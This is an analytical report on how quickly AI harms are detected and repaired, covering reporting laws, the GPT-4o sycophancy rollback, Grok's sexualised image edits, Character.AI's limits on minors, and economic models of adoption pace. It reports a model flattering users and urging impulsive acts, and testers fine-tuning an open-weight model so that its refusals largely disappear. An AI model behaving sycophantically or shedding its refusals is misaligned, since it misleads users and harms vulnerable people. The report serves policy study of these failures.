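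Voluntary reports are best at revealing harms that are rare without the product. If a chatbot gave instructions that led to an unusual poisoning, a handful of reports might be enough to reveal the problem, because that poisoning is otherwise so rare. Depression, loneliness and suicide are like the heart attacks, because they are common among people who have never used a chatbot. Thousands of reports could show that users suffer from these problems, but only a comparison with similar people who don't use chatbots could show whether chatbots make them worse. Some users might also have been worse off without a chatbot, and Mengesha and colleagues note that a full analysis would subtract the harm that AI prevents.

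Unlike AI monitors, drug regulators have prescriptions that record who took what and when, and an established place to send reports. But an AI developer can read what its product did, whereas a drug company cannot watch a pill at work in millions of patients. OpenAI, for example, can search its conversations for a particular kind of reply within days. AI faults that show up in the text itself should therefore take far less than 4.2 years to detect. For harms that show up only in people's lives, there is no obvious reason to expect AI companies to be quicker than drug regulators, and the number of users may grow much faster in the meantime.

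### Who has to report, and how soon

Some AI companies now have a legal duty to report serious incidents. The table gives the main rules, with the deadlines in the texts as originally adopted:

| Rule | Who must report | What | Time limit once the company knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers, and in some cases deployers, of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
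| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice | Providers of such models that have signed it | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious security breach; 2 for critical infrastructure |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
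| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

High-risk systems are those used for purposes such as hiring or medical care, and frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models. Reports under Article 73 go to national authorities, and reports under Article 55 go to the EU's AI Office. The code of practice is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. In California, reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

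Not all these duties apply yet. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in 2027. The EU's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases to December 2027 at the latest. The Article 73 deadlines may therefore not bind many companies yet. The state laws could also change. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, which would replace significant parts of state AI law with federal rules.

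All the fixed deadlines run from the moment the company learns of the incident, so they don't make it detect problems any sooner. They can make the company report what it knows, which helps if someone else needs the information to act, such as a regulator or a hospital that uses the same model. Even then, if use doubles every four weeks, it grows by 45% before a 15-day deadline.

The duties also leave out most of the harms in this section. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the laws in California and New York cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. A chatbot's poor replies to suicidal teenagers would not normally qualify, even if there were 4 million of them. In the EU, a death could count as a serious incident, but an ordinary consumer chatbot is usually not a high-risk system. The duty to report would then fall on the provider of the underlying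 model, and only if that model counts as a systemic risk. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required companies to report AI incidents as such.

Reports that do arrive may not reach the people who could spot a pattern. EU reports go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them, and neither state law requires public disclosure. The EU requires providers of high-risk systems and systemic-risk models to monitor them after release, but doesn't specify how they should analyse the results. To calculate a harm rate from incident reports, an authority would need to know how many people had used the feature at fault and for how long. Companies rarely publish these figures, although they usually have the data to calculate them.

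## How long repairs take and whom they reach

Once a company knows about a fault, it has to choose a repair, and some repairs take much longer than others. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a bad update to ChatGPT two days after recognising the problem. Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, barred minors from open-ended chats 13 months after the family of a teenager who had died sued it. Engineering explains little of the difference in speed between these two repairs.

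### Repairs from fastest to slowest

| Repair | Rough time | What usually sets the time |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the feature off | Minutes to hours | How long managers take to decide |
| Add an instruction or a filter | Hours to days | Checking that it doesn't block harmless requests |
| Restore an earlier model | Hours to days | Moving users across without disrupting the service |
| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | Finding the cause, then training and testing again |
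| Change the product's rules | Weeks to years | Identifying the people affected, and the loss of customers |
| Fix other firms' products built on the model | Days to months | Each firm's own engineering work |
| Change the law | Months to years | Passing it, waiting for its start date and enforcing it |

These ranges are rough, and most of the evidence for them comes from the cases below.

A filter is a separate program that blocks certain requests or replies. Engineers may be able to write one in a day, but they also have to find out how often it blocks harmless requests. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of the dangerous ones but blocks one harmless request in 1,000. It would block about 105 harmless requests for every dangerous one, and users would soon press the company to loosen it.

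A company can restore an earlier model quickly only if it has kept that model ready to run, and doing so brings back any faults that the new model had corrected. Retraining avoids this but takes longer. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o between May 2024 and the end of April 2025, about one every ten weeks, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Those were planned improvements, so an emergency repair could be faster, but hurried training leaves less time to find new faults.

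A crude repair made quickly can prevent more harm than a complete repair made later. In the earlier example, a feature pushed to a billion people causes one case of harm per million user-weeks, or 1,000 cases a week. If the company needs two weeks for a complete repair, 2,000 cases happen before then. If it instead adds a filter after one day that stops 80% of cases, and completes the repair after eight weeks, about 1,700 cases happen.

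### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's staff watched early use and feedback for two days and recognised the problem by Sunday. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in every conversation, to reduce the effect quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. On Tuesday Sam Altman announced that all free users were back on the old version and that paying users would follow, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

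Nobody knows how many people the update harmed, but OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Five days of use at that scale is about 360 million user-weeks, which a product with 1 million weekly users would take almost seven years to reach. The actual exposure was somewhat lower, because the update took a day to reach everyone and the new instructions weakened its effect from Sunday night.

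OpenAI could have caught the fault before launch. Some of its expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. But the automated test results were good, none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good.

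A larger trial would probably have given the same misleading result, because people enjoy flattery. Statistical rules about sample size apply only if testers can recognise a failure, and many of them apparently took this one for an improvement. OpenAI suspects that the training had the same weakness. It had begun rewarding the model for replies that users marked with a thumbs-up, which may have weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check.

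After launch, almost everything favoured a quick repair. OpenAI controlled every copy of the model in ChatGPT and still had the old version, and the fault was visible in the replies. The company also had little to lose by withdrawing an update it hadn't announced prominently. But the rollback removed only the sycophancy that the update had added, and state prosecutors have since accused OpenAI of making ChatGPT too agreeable in general.

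### Grok's images in the winter of 2025–26

On 29 December 2025, the social network X gave its users a feature for altering photos of real people, according to *The Independent*. Grok, a chatbot made by X's owner, xAI, edited the photos and posted the results publicly. Two days later Elon Musk, who runs both companies, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, for *The New York Times*, that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, compared with about 312,000 in the previous nine.

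The two main estimates of how many of these images were sexualised differ in scope. Conger and colleagues used AI models to sort 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, also counted men and children, and included anyone in underwear or swimwear. It classed 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days.

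The same sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the Center estimated that the feature had produced more than 23,000 such images in less than two weeks. Given sampling error, the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000, or outside that range if ages were misjudged.

Outsiders noticed the problem quickly. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that by 3 January Grok's account had posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them", though a chatbot's post is weak evidence of what its engineers knew. On 5 January the research group AI Forensics published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), an analysis of more than 20,000 of Grok's images that found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them, so X had no excuse for not knowing about the problem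 from then on.

X made its first repair on 8 January, when it limited image creation to paying users. (The Independent dates this to 9 January, perhaps because of time zones.) The limit greatly reduced the number of images but left the feature unchanged. DW reported that on 14 January X announced it had blocked Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for paying users too, and had begun blocking some image requests by location. At the Center's average of about 270,000 sexualised images a day, Grok would have produced about 800,000 in the three days between AI Forensics' report and the first restriction alone.

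X could have switched the feature off on any of those days, so engineering doesn't explain the delay. On 6 January X's head of product wrote that the site had just had its highest engagement ever. That gave the company a reason to keep the feature, though it doesn't prove that X waited for that reason. Staffing may have mattered too. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

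The January repair was also narrow. Conger and colleagues found that Grok ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said that the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

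### Teenagers and companion chatbots

Character.AI was already in use in September 2022 (Edwards, 2025, *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*). Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, died by suicide after forming sexual relationships with its characters, and his family filed a wrongful-death suit in October 2024. On the day they sued, Character.AI introduced changes intended to stop minors from having sexual conversations with chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. The company later added a tool for parents and notifications about time spent in the app.

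A year after the suit, the company went much further, announcing on 29 October 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats by 25 November, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. Until the deadline, they could chat for up to two hours a day. Australia's eSafety Commissioner lists the ban as in force from 25 November. Character.AI and Google settled the families' suits in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), so no court decided whether the chatbots had contributed to the deaths.

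It is hard to say how many minors the ban affected. Edwards reported about 20 million monthly users, of whom fewer than 10% (fewer than 2 million) said they were under 18. But Mengesha and colleagues put the total number of users in 2025 at 45 million, and children can easily lie about their age.

The 13 months between the first lawsuit against the company and the ban were long enough for a 14-year-old to start using the service, come to depend on it and be harmed. User-weeks are therefore a poor basis for comparing this case with ChatGPT's sycophantic update. Even if a million minors used the service every week, those 13 months would come to only about 56 million user-weeks, far less than ChatGPT accumulated in five days with the update.

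The repair was probably slow for several reasons. No single reply contained the whole problem, and people still dispute how far chatbots cause such deaths. The company also had to find out which users were minors, which can require facial recognition or identity documents if its other methods fail. Restrictions also drove users away. The chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said that the earlier protections had lost the company much of its under-18 user base, and he expected the ban to be just as unpopular, according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*.

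### The lags side by side

| | GPT-4o update | Grok's image editing on X | Minors on Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 24–25 April 2025 | 29 December 2025 | In use by September 2022 |
| Company knew | 27 April | 5 January 2026 at the latest | October 2024 at the latest |
| First repair | Night of 27 April | 8 January | October 2024 |
| Main repair | 29 April | 14 January, on X only | 25 November 2025 |
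| Detection lag | 3 days | Up to 7 days | Up to 25 months |
| Lag from detection to main repair | 2 days | 9 days | 13 months |
| Reach | Up to 500 million weekly users | 1.8 to 3 million sexualised images | Probably 2 million or more minors |

In all three cases, the company introduced a partial repair much sooner than the main one. The main repair took longer where the company had more to lose by making it. But three cases are too few to establish a rule, especially since they also differ in how easily people could see the harm.

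These three cases are also not a random sample of AI faults. All three made the news because they were large or shocking, and two became legal matters. A company that fixes a small fault within a day of finding it has little reason to publish the dates, so famous cases probably overstate how long a typical repair takes. Faults that nobody has noticed yet are missing too, so famous cases probably understate how long detection takes, perhaps by a lot for harms that develop slowly.

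The dates also depend on what counts as a launch. For GPT-4o it was one update to an existing product, while for Character.AI it was the whole service. If Character.AI changed its models in 2023 in a way that made teenagers more attached to them, the lag for that fault would be shorter than the table suggests.

### What a central fix cannot reach

In all three cases the company ran the model on its own computers. When people download an open-weight model, its maker can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Users can also undo a repair. A November 2026 report by the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party describes tests on the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. For about $4,400, testers cut the share of harmful requests the model refused from about 95% to between 3% and 6%,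 as Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) recounts.

Attacks by AI agents show that a central repair can do little once the tools are public. In 2026 hackers attacked universities in East Asia with agents running on Cairn, an open-source framework. Bot Mutiny reported that Amazon's security researchers concluded the agents had found and exploited a software flaw that was probably unknown before. According to public reports that the two chairmen cite, in late September and early October an attacker used an open-source AI hacking tool and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to break into several of South Korea's largest banks within days.

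Neither case fits the table above, because no company could end it by withdrawing a product. Defenders have to repair the targets instead. The maker of the vulnerable software can patch the flaw, but the attackers still have their agents, so each organisation that uses the software remains at risk until it installs the patch. The full repair therefore takes as long as the slowest organisation takes to install it.

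The chairmen are mainly worried about American companies that build their products on Chinese models. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. It also uses them to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the main open-model repository over the preceding year.

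The chairmen's own evidence suggests that companies could remove these models faster than news coverage implied. Smalley (2026) wrote in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that, according to the report, removing them later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The chairmen do warn of this, but by analogy with equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace. For AI models, they write that replacement "can take months of work". DoorDash told them that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses to a different model almost immediately.

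Months is therefore the better estimate for a company that knows where it uses each model. Across the whole economy, replacing a model could well take years, because many companies don't know this. Anyone can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into another product. Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool, Cursor, on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified it. The chairmen want companies to keep an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside each product. This would shorten the search for affected products, though it wouldn't make replacing the model easier.

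Six months is still a long time for a fault to remain in a busy service. If Airbnb took that long to replace its assistant, the assistant would handle more than 14 million exchanges in the meantime, unless the company switched it off and sent customers to human staff. But a downloaded model also protects a business from bad updates. If Alibaba released a worse version of Qwen, Airbnb's copies would stay the same until Airbnb chose to change them. Airbnb can also retrain those copies itself.

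Even when developers run their models themselves, they often let business customers stay on a version fixed at a particular date, because a customer may have spent months adjusting its instructions and checks to that version. This protects customers from updates like the one in April 2025, but a repair that exists only in a newer version doesn't reach them until they switch.

Some users resist repairs because they are attached to what the company wants to remove. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people objected that OpenAI restored the older model for paying customers within days. Character.AI reduced minors' access over about a month instead of ending it at once. That left them exposed for longer, but a sudden end might have been hard on someone who relied on a character for comfort. Some users may also move to a different chatbot, perhaps one with fewer protections,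 and the original company can no longer see what happens to them.

Repairing a model does not undo the harm it has already caused. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that on 15 January, the day after X announced its restrictions, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still publicly accessible. If the sample is representative, that is nearly 7,000 images in total. Even after X removed a post, people could open the image through a direct link. The repair lag as defined here ended for people whose photos Grok could no longer alter, but those already pictured also needed the existing images removed, and that work was unfinished.

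### Schools, courts and legislatures

Public bodies respond more slowly than companies, partly because they have to act through general rules. In September 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT's launch, the two largest US school districts restricted students' use of generative AI. New York City banned it in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026).

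New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks in January 2023, within weeks of its launch, and lifted the block that May. A school district can block access almost as fast as a company can, but deciding what students should be allowed to do takes much longer. Its rules also apply only at school, so they have little effect on a teenager who talks to a chatbot at home at night.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own courts, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting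 children* (2026) reports that the states are suing under their consumer protection laws, so they don't have to wait for legislatures to pass laws about chatbots. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). OpenAI says its protections for young people are better than those in many other AI products.

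These suits came almost four years after ChatGPT's launch, and the product has changed a great deal since then. OpenAI released a version for teenagers, with stricter protections and parental controls, in August 2026, and Mengesha and colleagues' estimates suggest that ChatGPT's replies about self-harm had improved considerably by late 2025. A court may therefore spend years judging models that nobody uses any more. It can still impose penalties for past harm, but it will have difficulty writing an order about safeguards that still fits the product when the order takes effect.

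Regulators have been slow with Grok too. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X in January 2026 and took until October to begin deciding whether X had broken the law. The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December. An EU ban on AI tools that create sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban came about eleven months after the Grok images appeared, which is quick for a law.

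A law doesn't necessarily change anything as soon as it takes effect. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU just after the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). That is too early to call the ban a failure. But The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned a week earlier that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework for enforcing it.

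Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed a new law. The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and she argues that this covers Grok because it is part of X or closely tied to it. X's three annual risk reports never assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". If she is right, most of the EU's delay was in enforcement, and passing new rules faster might not protect people any sooner.

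But legal pressure can work long before a judgment. Character.AI introduced its first limits for minors on the day the Setzer family sued. X changed its systems during Ofcom's investigation, after the regulator found that some users who hadn't verified their age could still see pornography. Both companies may have been planning these changes anyway, but the timing suggests that an investigation or a lawsuit can prompt a repair within days or months, even if the ruling takes years.

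## Economic models of how fast adoption should be

Lawsuits and bans usually come after a product has spread. Several economists have asked how fast society should let a technology spread while nobody knows how harmful it is. Slow adoption gives up benefits, but it limits the damage if the technology turns out to be harmful and some users can't switch back. The main models all include this trade-off but differ in whether people learn about the harm by waiting, by using the technology, or both.

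### Learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, such as mass unemployment or disinformation that damages democracy. If it does, the disaster harms every sector using the new technology, and some of those sectors can't switch back.

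Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming, given that none has happened yet, and λ the rate at which it arrives if it is coming. Over a short time dt, a coming disaster fails to arrive with probability 1 − λdt. By Bayes' rule, after that time without a disaster the probability is μ(1 − λdt)/(1 − μλdt), which leads to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

Each year without a disaster therefore makes society more confident in the technology. The equation leaves out the number of sectors using the technology, so society learns as fast with no adoption as with full adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption mainly for simplicity, and defend it by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread.

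A sector should switch once its extra output this year exceeds its expected loss from a disaster. That loss is the chance of a disaster this year, μλ, times the chance η that the sector can't switch back, times the present value of being stuck. If sectors differ only in how much damage they would suffer, those with damage below a threshold D should adopt:

D = 1 + (ρ − g)[(1 − 1/Q)/(μλη) − 1/(Q(ρ − g₀))].

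D is a multiple of the sector's output with the new technology, and Q is the new technology's quality relative to the old one's. The two technologies improve at rates g and g₀, and ρ is the discount rate.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, a disaster is coming with probability 20% and would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology would be stuck with it, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year, the discount rate is 4%, and the two technologies start out equally good. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. The formula gives these paths:

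| Year | Chance that a disaster is coming | Best adoption, 2.6% growth | Best adoption, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up because μ is in the denominator of the formula. Once μ is small, it falls by nearly 5% a year, so the potential damage that society can accept compounds at about 5% a year. The growing quality gap adds to this growth.

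More surprisingly, the faster-improving technology should spread more slowly after about year 22. A sector stuck with a harmful technology suffers losses that grow as the technology improves. With a discount rate of ρ and a growth rate of g, the present value of those losses is 1/(ρ − g) times the first year's loss, which is 71 times at 2.6% growth and 500 times at 3.8%. Most of the benefits of the faster-improving technology also lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up little of their total value. The result holds only when the damage exceeds what the technology produces. If the damage is smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt faster.

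Changing one input at a time in the same formula shows how much the example depends on the numbers:

| Change | Full adoption, 2.6% growth | Full adoption, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | year 43 | year 59 |
| Discount rate of 5% instead of 4% | year 36 | year 32 |
| New technology 20% better at the start | year 35 | year 57 |
| Disaster takes 2 years to arrive on average, not 20 | year 11 | year 13 |

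At a discount rate of 5%, the faster-growing technology should finish spreading first, so the surprising result in the original example comes largely from using a growth rate (3.8%) close to the discount rate (4%). A head start in quality mostly affects when adoption should begin, moving the start for the slower-growing technology from year 18 to year 3. The decades of delay come mainly from the assumption that learning takes decades, so they are a poor guide for harms that would appear within a year or two.

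Acemoglu and Lensman's case for regulation depends less on these numbers. Firms bear only part of the damage they cause, so they adopt too early. In one version of the example, a firm bears the square root of the damage, so if the damage in its sector is four, it bears only two. By the formula, firms would finish adopting around years 31 and 40 instead of 43 and 59. They may also adopt in the wrong order, since disinformation could be disastrous for a democracy but profitable for a social media company. A separate tax for each sector would correct both problems, but the government would need to know the damage in every sector. A cruder rule that bars adoption in the most dangerous sectors until a set date can still be better than no regulation.

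### Learning by use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that nobody discovers the harm unless people use the technology.

The model has two periods. In the first, a planner acting for society chooses a share x of possible adoption. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period, but with probability μ the technology is harmful and also does damage d, which is larger than b. The planner multiplies second-period values by δ. If the technology is harmful, the planner finds out after the first period with probability x, which rises from zero with no adoption to one with full adoption.

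If b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, then without learning the planner should adopt when b exceeds μd, that is, when μ is below 0.25.

Now suppose that the planner can learn and can also reverse adoption. If the planner adopts fully and then stops if harm appears, the expected value is

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b.

This is positive if μ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), or about 0.39. If μ is 0.3, the first period has an expected loss of 0.2. But the technology has a 70% chance of being harmless and worth 0.9 in the second period, so the total is −0.2 + 0.63 = 0.43. The planner should accept the expected loss in the first period because adoption reveals whether the technology is harmful.

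If adoption is irreversible, the planner is stuck with x when harm appears. Assuming full adoption in the second period if no harm has appeared, the expected value is

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x).

The second term is largest at x = ½, because low adoption reveals little and high adoption leaves little room to act on the discovery. Setting the derivative to zero gives

x = ½ + (b − μd)/(2δμ(d − b)).

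With μ at 0.2, the best first-period adoption is about 69%. The full set of cut-offs is:

| | Adopt fully if μ is below | Adopt partly if μ is below |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.25 | – |
| Learning by use, reversible | 0.39 | – |
| Learning by use, irreversible | 0.15 | 0.29 |

The January 2024 draft prints different formulas, which don't follow from its own objective function. Its cut-off for reversible adoption comes to 0.61, so the planner would adopt fully at μ = 0.6, with an expected loss of 1.04. Its formula for partial adoption gives 94% at μ = 0.2, and its upper limit for partial adoption is 0.33. The errors don't affect the general argument that being able to learn about harm only through use is usually a reason to adopt sooner, especially if adoption is reversible. The version published in *Economic Policy* (Gans 2025) also makes this argument.

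Irreversibility brings the recommended adoption levels for optimists and pessimists closer together. An optimist with μ at 0.2, who would adopt fully without learning, should hold back a third of adoption. A pessimist with μ at 0.27, who would not adopt at all, should adopt partly to find out more.

Gans calls Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption "lab learning" because the harm is found without releasing the product. If a laboratory is equally likely to find harm at any level of use, the planner learns nothing extra from adoption. Learning then has no effect on the best level of first-period adoption when adoption is reversible, but it gives optimists a reason to wait when adoption is irreversible. A pause is therefore worthwhile only if someone learns something during it.

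### A speed limit that follows the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. Information about the technology can arrive because use has grown, because time has passed, or only when both have happened, as with a side effect that takes years to appear in a large population.

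The firm knows at least as much about the technology as the regulator does, and the regulator can't tell what else the firm might learn. The firm is also less cautious than society, because it bears less of the harm or captures more of the gains.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator caps the technology's scale at the level it would choose itself, given the public evidence. The firm pays nothing below the cap and may not go above it. The regulator raises the next cap if the evidence is good and can stop all further growth if it is bad, but it never lowers the cap.

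In a version of Gans's irreversible example, the cap would be 69% in the first period. It would then rise to 100% if no harm had appeared and otherwise stay at 69%.

The paper proves two theorems about this policy. The first is that the speed limit is *robust*, meaning that no policy has a better worst-case result for society across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences it might have within the model. If the firm has no private information, a regulator can't do better than choosing the path itself, and the cap reproduces that path if the firm goes as fast as it is allowed to. If the firm goes slower, it must have learned something worrying or expect to learn something useful by waiting. Because the firm is less cautious than society, any reason that makes it hold back is also good enough for society, which does at least as well as a result.

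According to the second theorem, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is the only robust policy that is also time-consistent. A time-consistent policy is one the regulator would keep, because at no point would switching to another policy do at least as well against every kind of firm and better against some.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) explains why a tax can do much worse than a hard limit. As a firm develops a technology, each month without a disaster can make it just optimistic enough to continue, even though society, with the same evidence, would stop. A simple tax on development may never make the firm stop, and the possible losses have no upper bound.

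The "robust" cap protects society when the regulator is ignorant about the firm, but not when the regulator is wrong about the technology. If the regulator starts out too confident that a product is safe, it will set the cap too high, and the guarantee will be based on the wrong odds. A cap also doesn't help when a firm is too cautious to release a useful product. Gans cites a study of medical implants in which patenting fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability, so this is a real possibility.

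### How real harms come to light

Few AI harms fit either extreme. Researchers discovered without a wide release that rewording a harmful request in the past tense can get around safety training, but a failure that happens once in ten million uses will probably show up only in a popular product. The effects of chatbots on schools, elections or jobs are even harder to test in advance, because they depend on how people change their behaviour. A small trial might show that a chatbot helps students write essays, but not what happens when teachers can no longer rely on essays to assess students.

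Workers lose skills only after using AI for some time. *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai 2026) models an economy in which AI makes workers more productive now but may slow the growth of their expertise, and in which AI learns from records of what workers do. Workers use AI too much because they don't bear the damage this does to those records. In the simulated economy, some workers stay highly skilled while others become wholly dependent on AI. As with other slow harms, adding users would not reveal the loss of skills much sooner.

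Even for harms that people find only through use, Gans's model probably overstates how much use is needed. It assumes that doubling adoption doubles the chance of discovery, up to 100%. But by the rule of three, 3 million user-weeks without a case are enough to rule out a harm rate of one in a million, and that is a tiny fraction of the use in a billion-user launch.

The model in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) assumes that the chance of learning rises quickly with the first users and reaches 100% beyond some number of users. Suppose, similarly, that 5% adoption in Gans's example is enough to reveal the harm for certain. If adoption is irreversible and μ is 0.2, the planner should then start with 5% instead of 69%, which raises the expected value from 0.43 to 0.70. If adoption is reversible and μ is 0.3, starting with 5% has an expected value of 0.62,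 compared with 0.43 for full adoption. Starting at 100% is still best for optimists, but only those with μ below 0.25 if adoption is reversible, or below about 0.15 if it is irreversible.

Gans seems to have a similar policy in mind. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), a commentary for a general audience, favours small-scale experiments that find harms while it is still possible to limit them. "Learn by use" is therefore a good reason not to wait for perfect laboratory evidence, but a weak reason to give a product to everyone at once. The argument is strongest when the aim is to learn about effects on schools and jobs that a 5% trial might miss.

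All these models also assume that someone notices the harm. If full adoption in Gans's reversible example revealed the harm only half the time, the cut-off for adopting would fall from 0.39 to 0.30. Suppose people in Acemoglu and Lensman's model recognise a disaster four years after it begins, which is about the median time from a new drug's approval to a serious safety action. The probability in year 20 should then be the 10% their equation gives for year 16, instead of 8%. That 10% includes the chance that the disaster has already begun. Many users of AI products never report harm, so a year without reported harm is weaker evidence of safety than either model assumes.

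### Reversing adoption takes time

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of sectors would be unable to stop using AI after a disaster. Schools are their example, since removing chatbots may be impossible even if they harm learning. New York City's ban in elementary and middle schools will be an early test of whether schools can remove them. Most firms could probably still give up AI in 2026. OpenAI withdrew its flattering ChatGPT update within days, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

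Gans treats reversible and irreversible adoption as separate cases, but a repair lag connects them. If people keep using the technology for a share r of the second period after the planner discovers the harm, the value of reversible adoption falls by δrμx²(d − b). Setting r = 0 gives the reversible case, and r = 1 gives the irreversible case. When r = 0.5, the planner should adopt fully only if μ is below 0.25, and partly if μ is between 0.25 and about 0.31.

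If the discount rate is 4% a year, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, a δ of 0.9 corresponds to a period of about 2.6 years. OpenAI's two-day rollback would then be almost instant. Character.AI also controlled its product, but its 13-month repair would take up about 40% of a period. A developer that justifies a fast launch by saying it can reverse the launch should therefore be able to show how quickly it has reversed such launches before.

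Waiting can also give people time to make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their theorems still hold if a harmful technology can become harmless over time, for instance because researchers find a remedy or a legislature passes a law. They assume that wider use never speeds this up and may slow it down. The best cap then depends on how quickly people can repair harm as well as how quickly they learn about it. A regulator that knew about a fault but had no remedy would have reason to keep the cap low until one was ready.

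### Who could enforce a cap, and what delay costs

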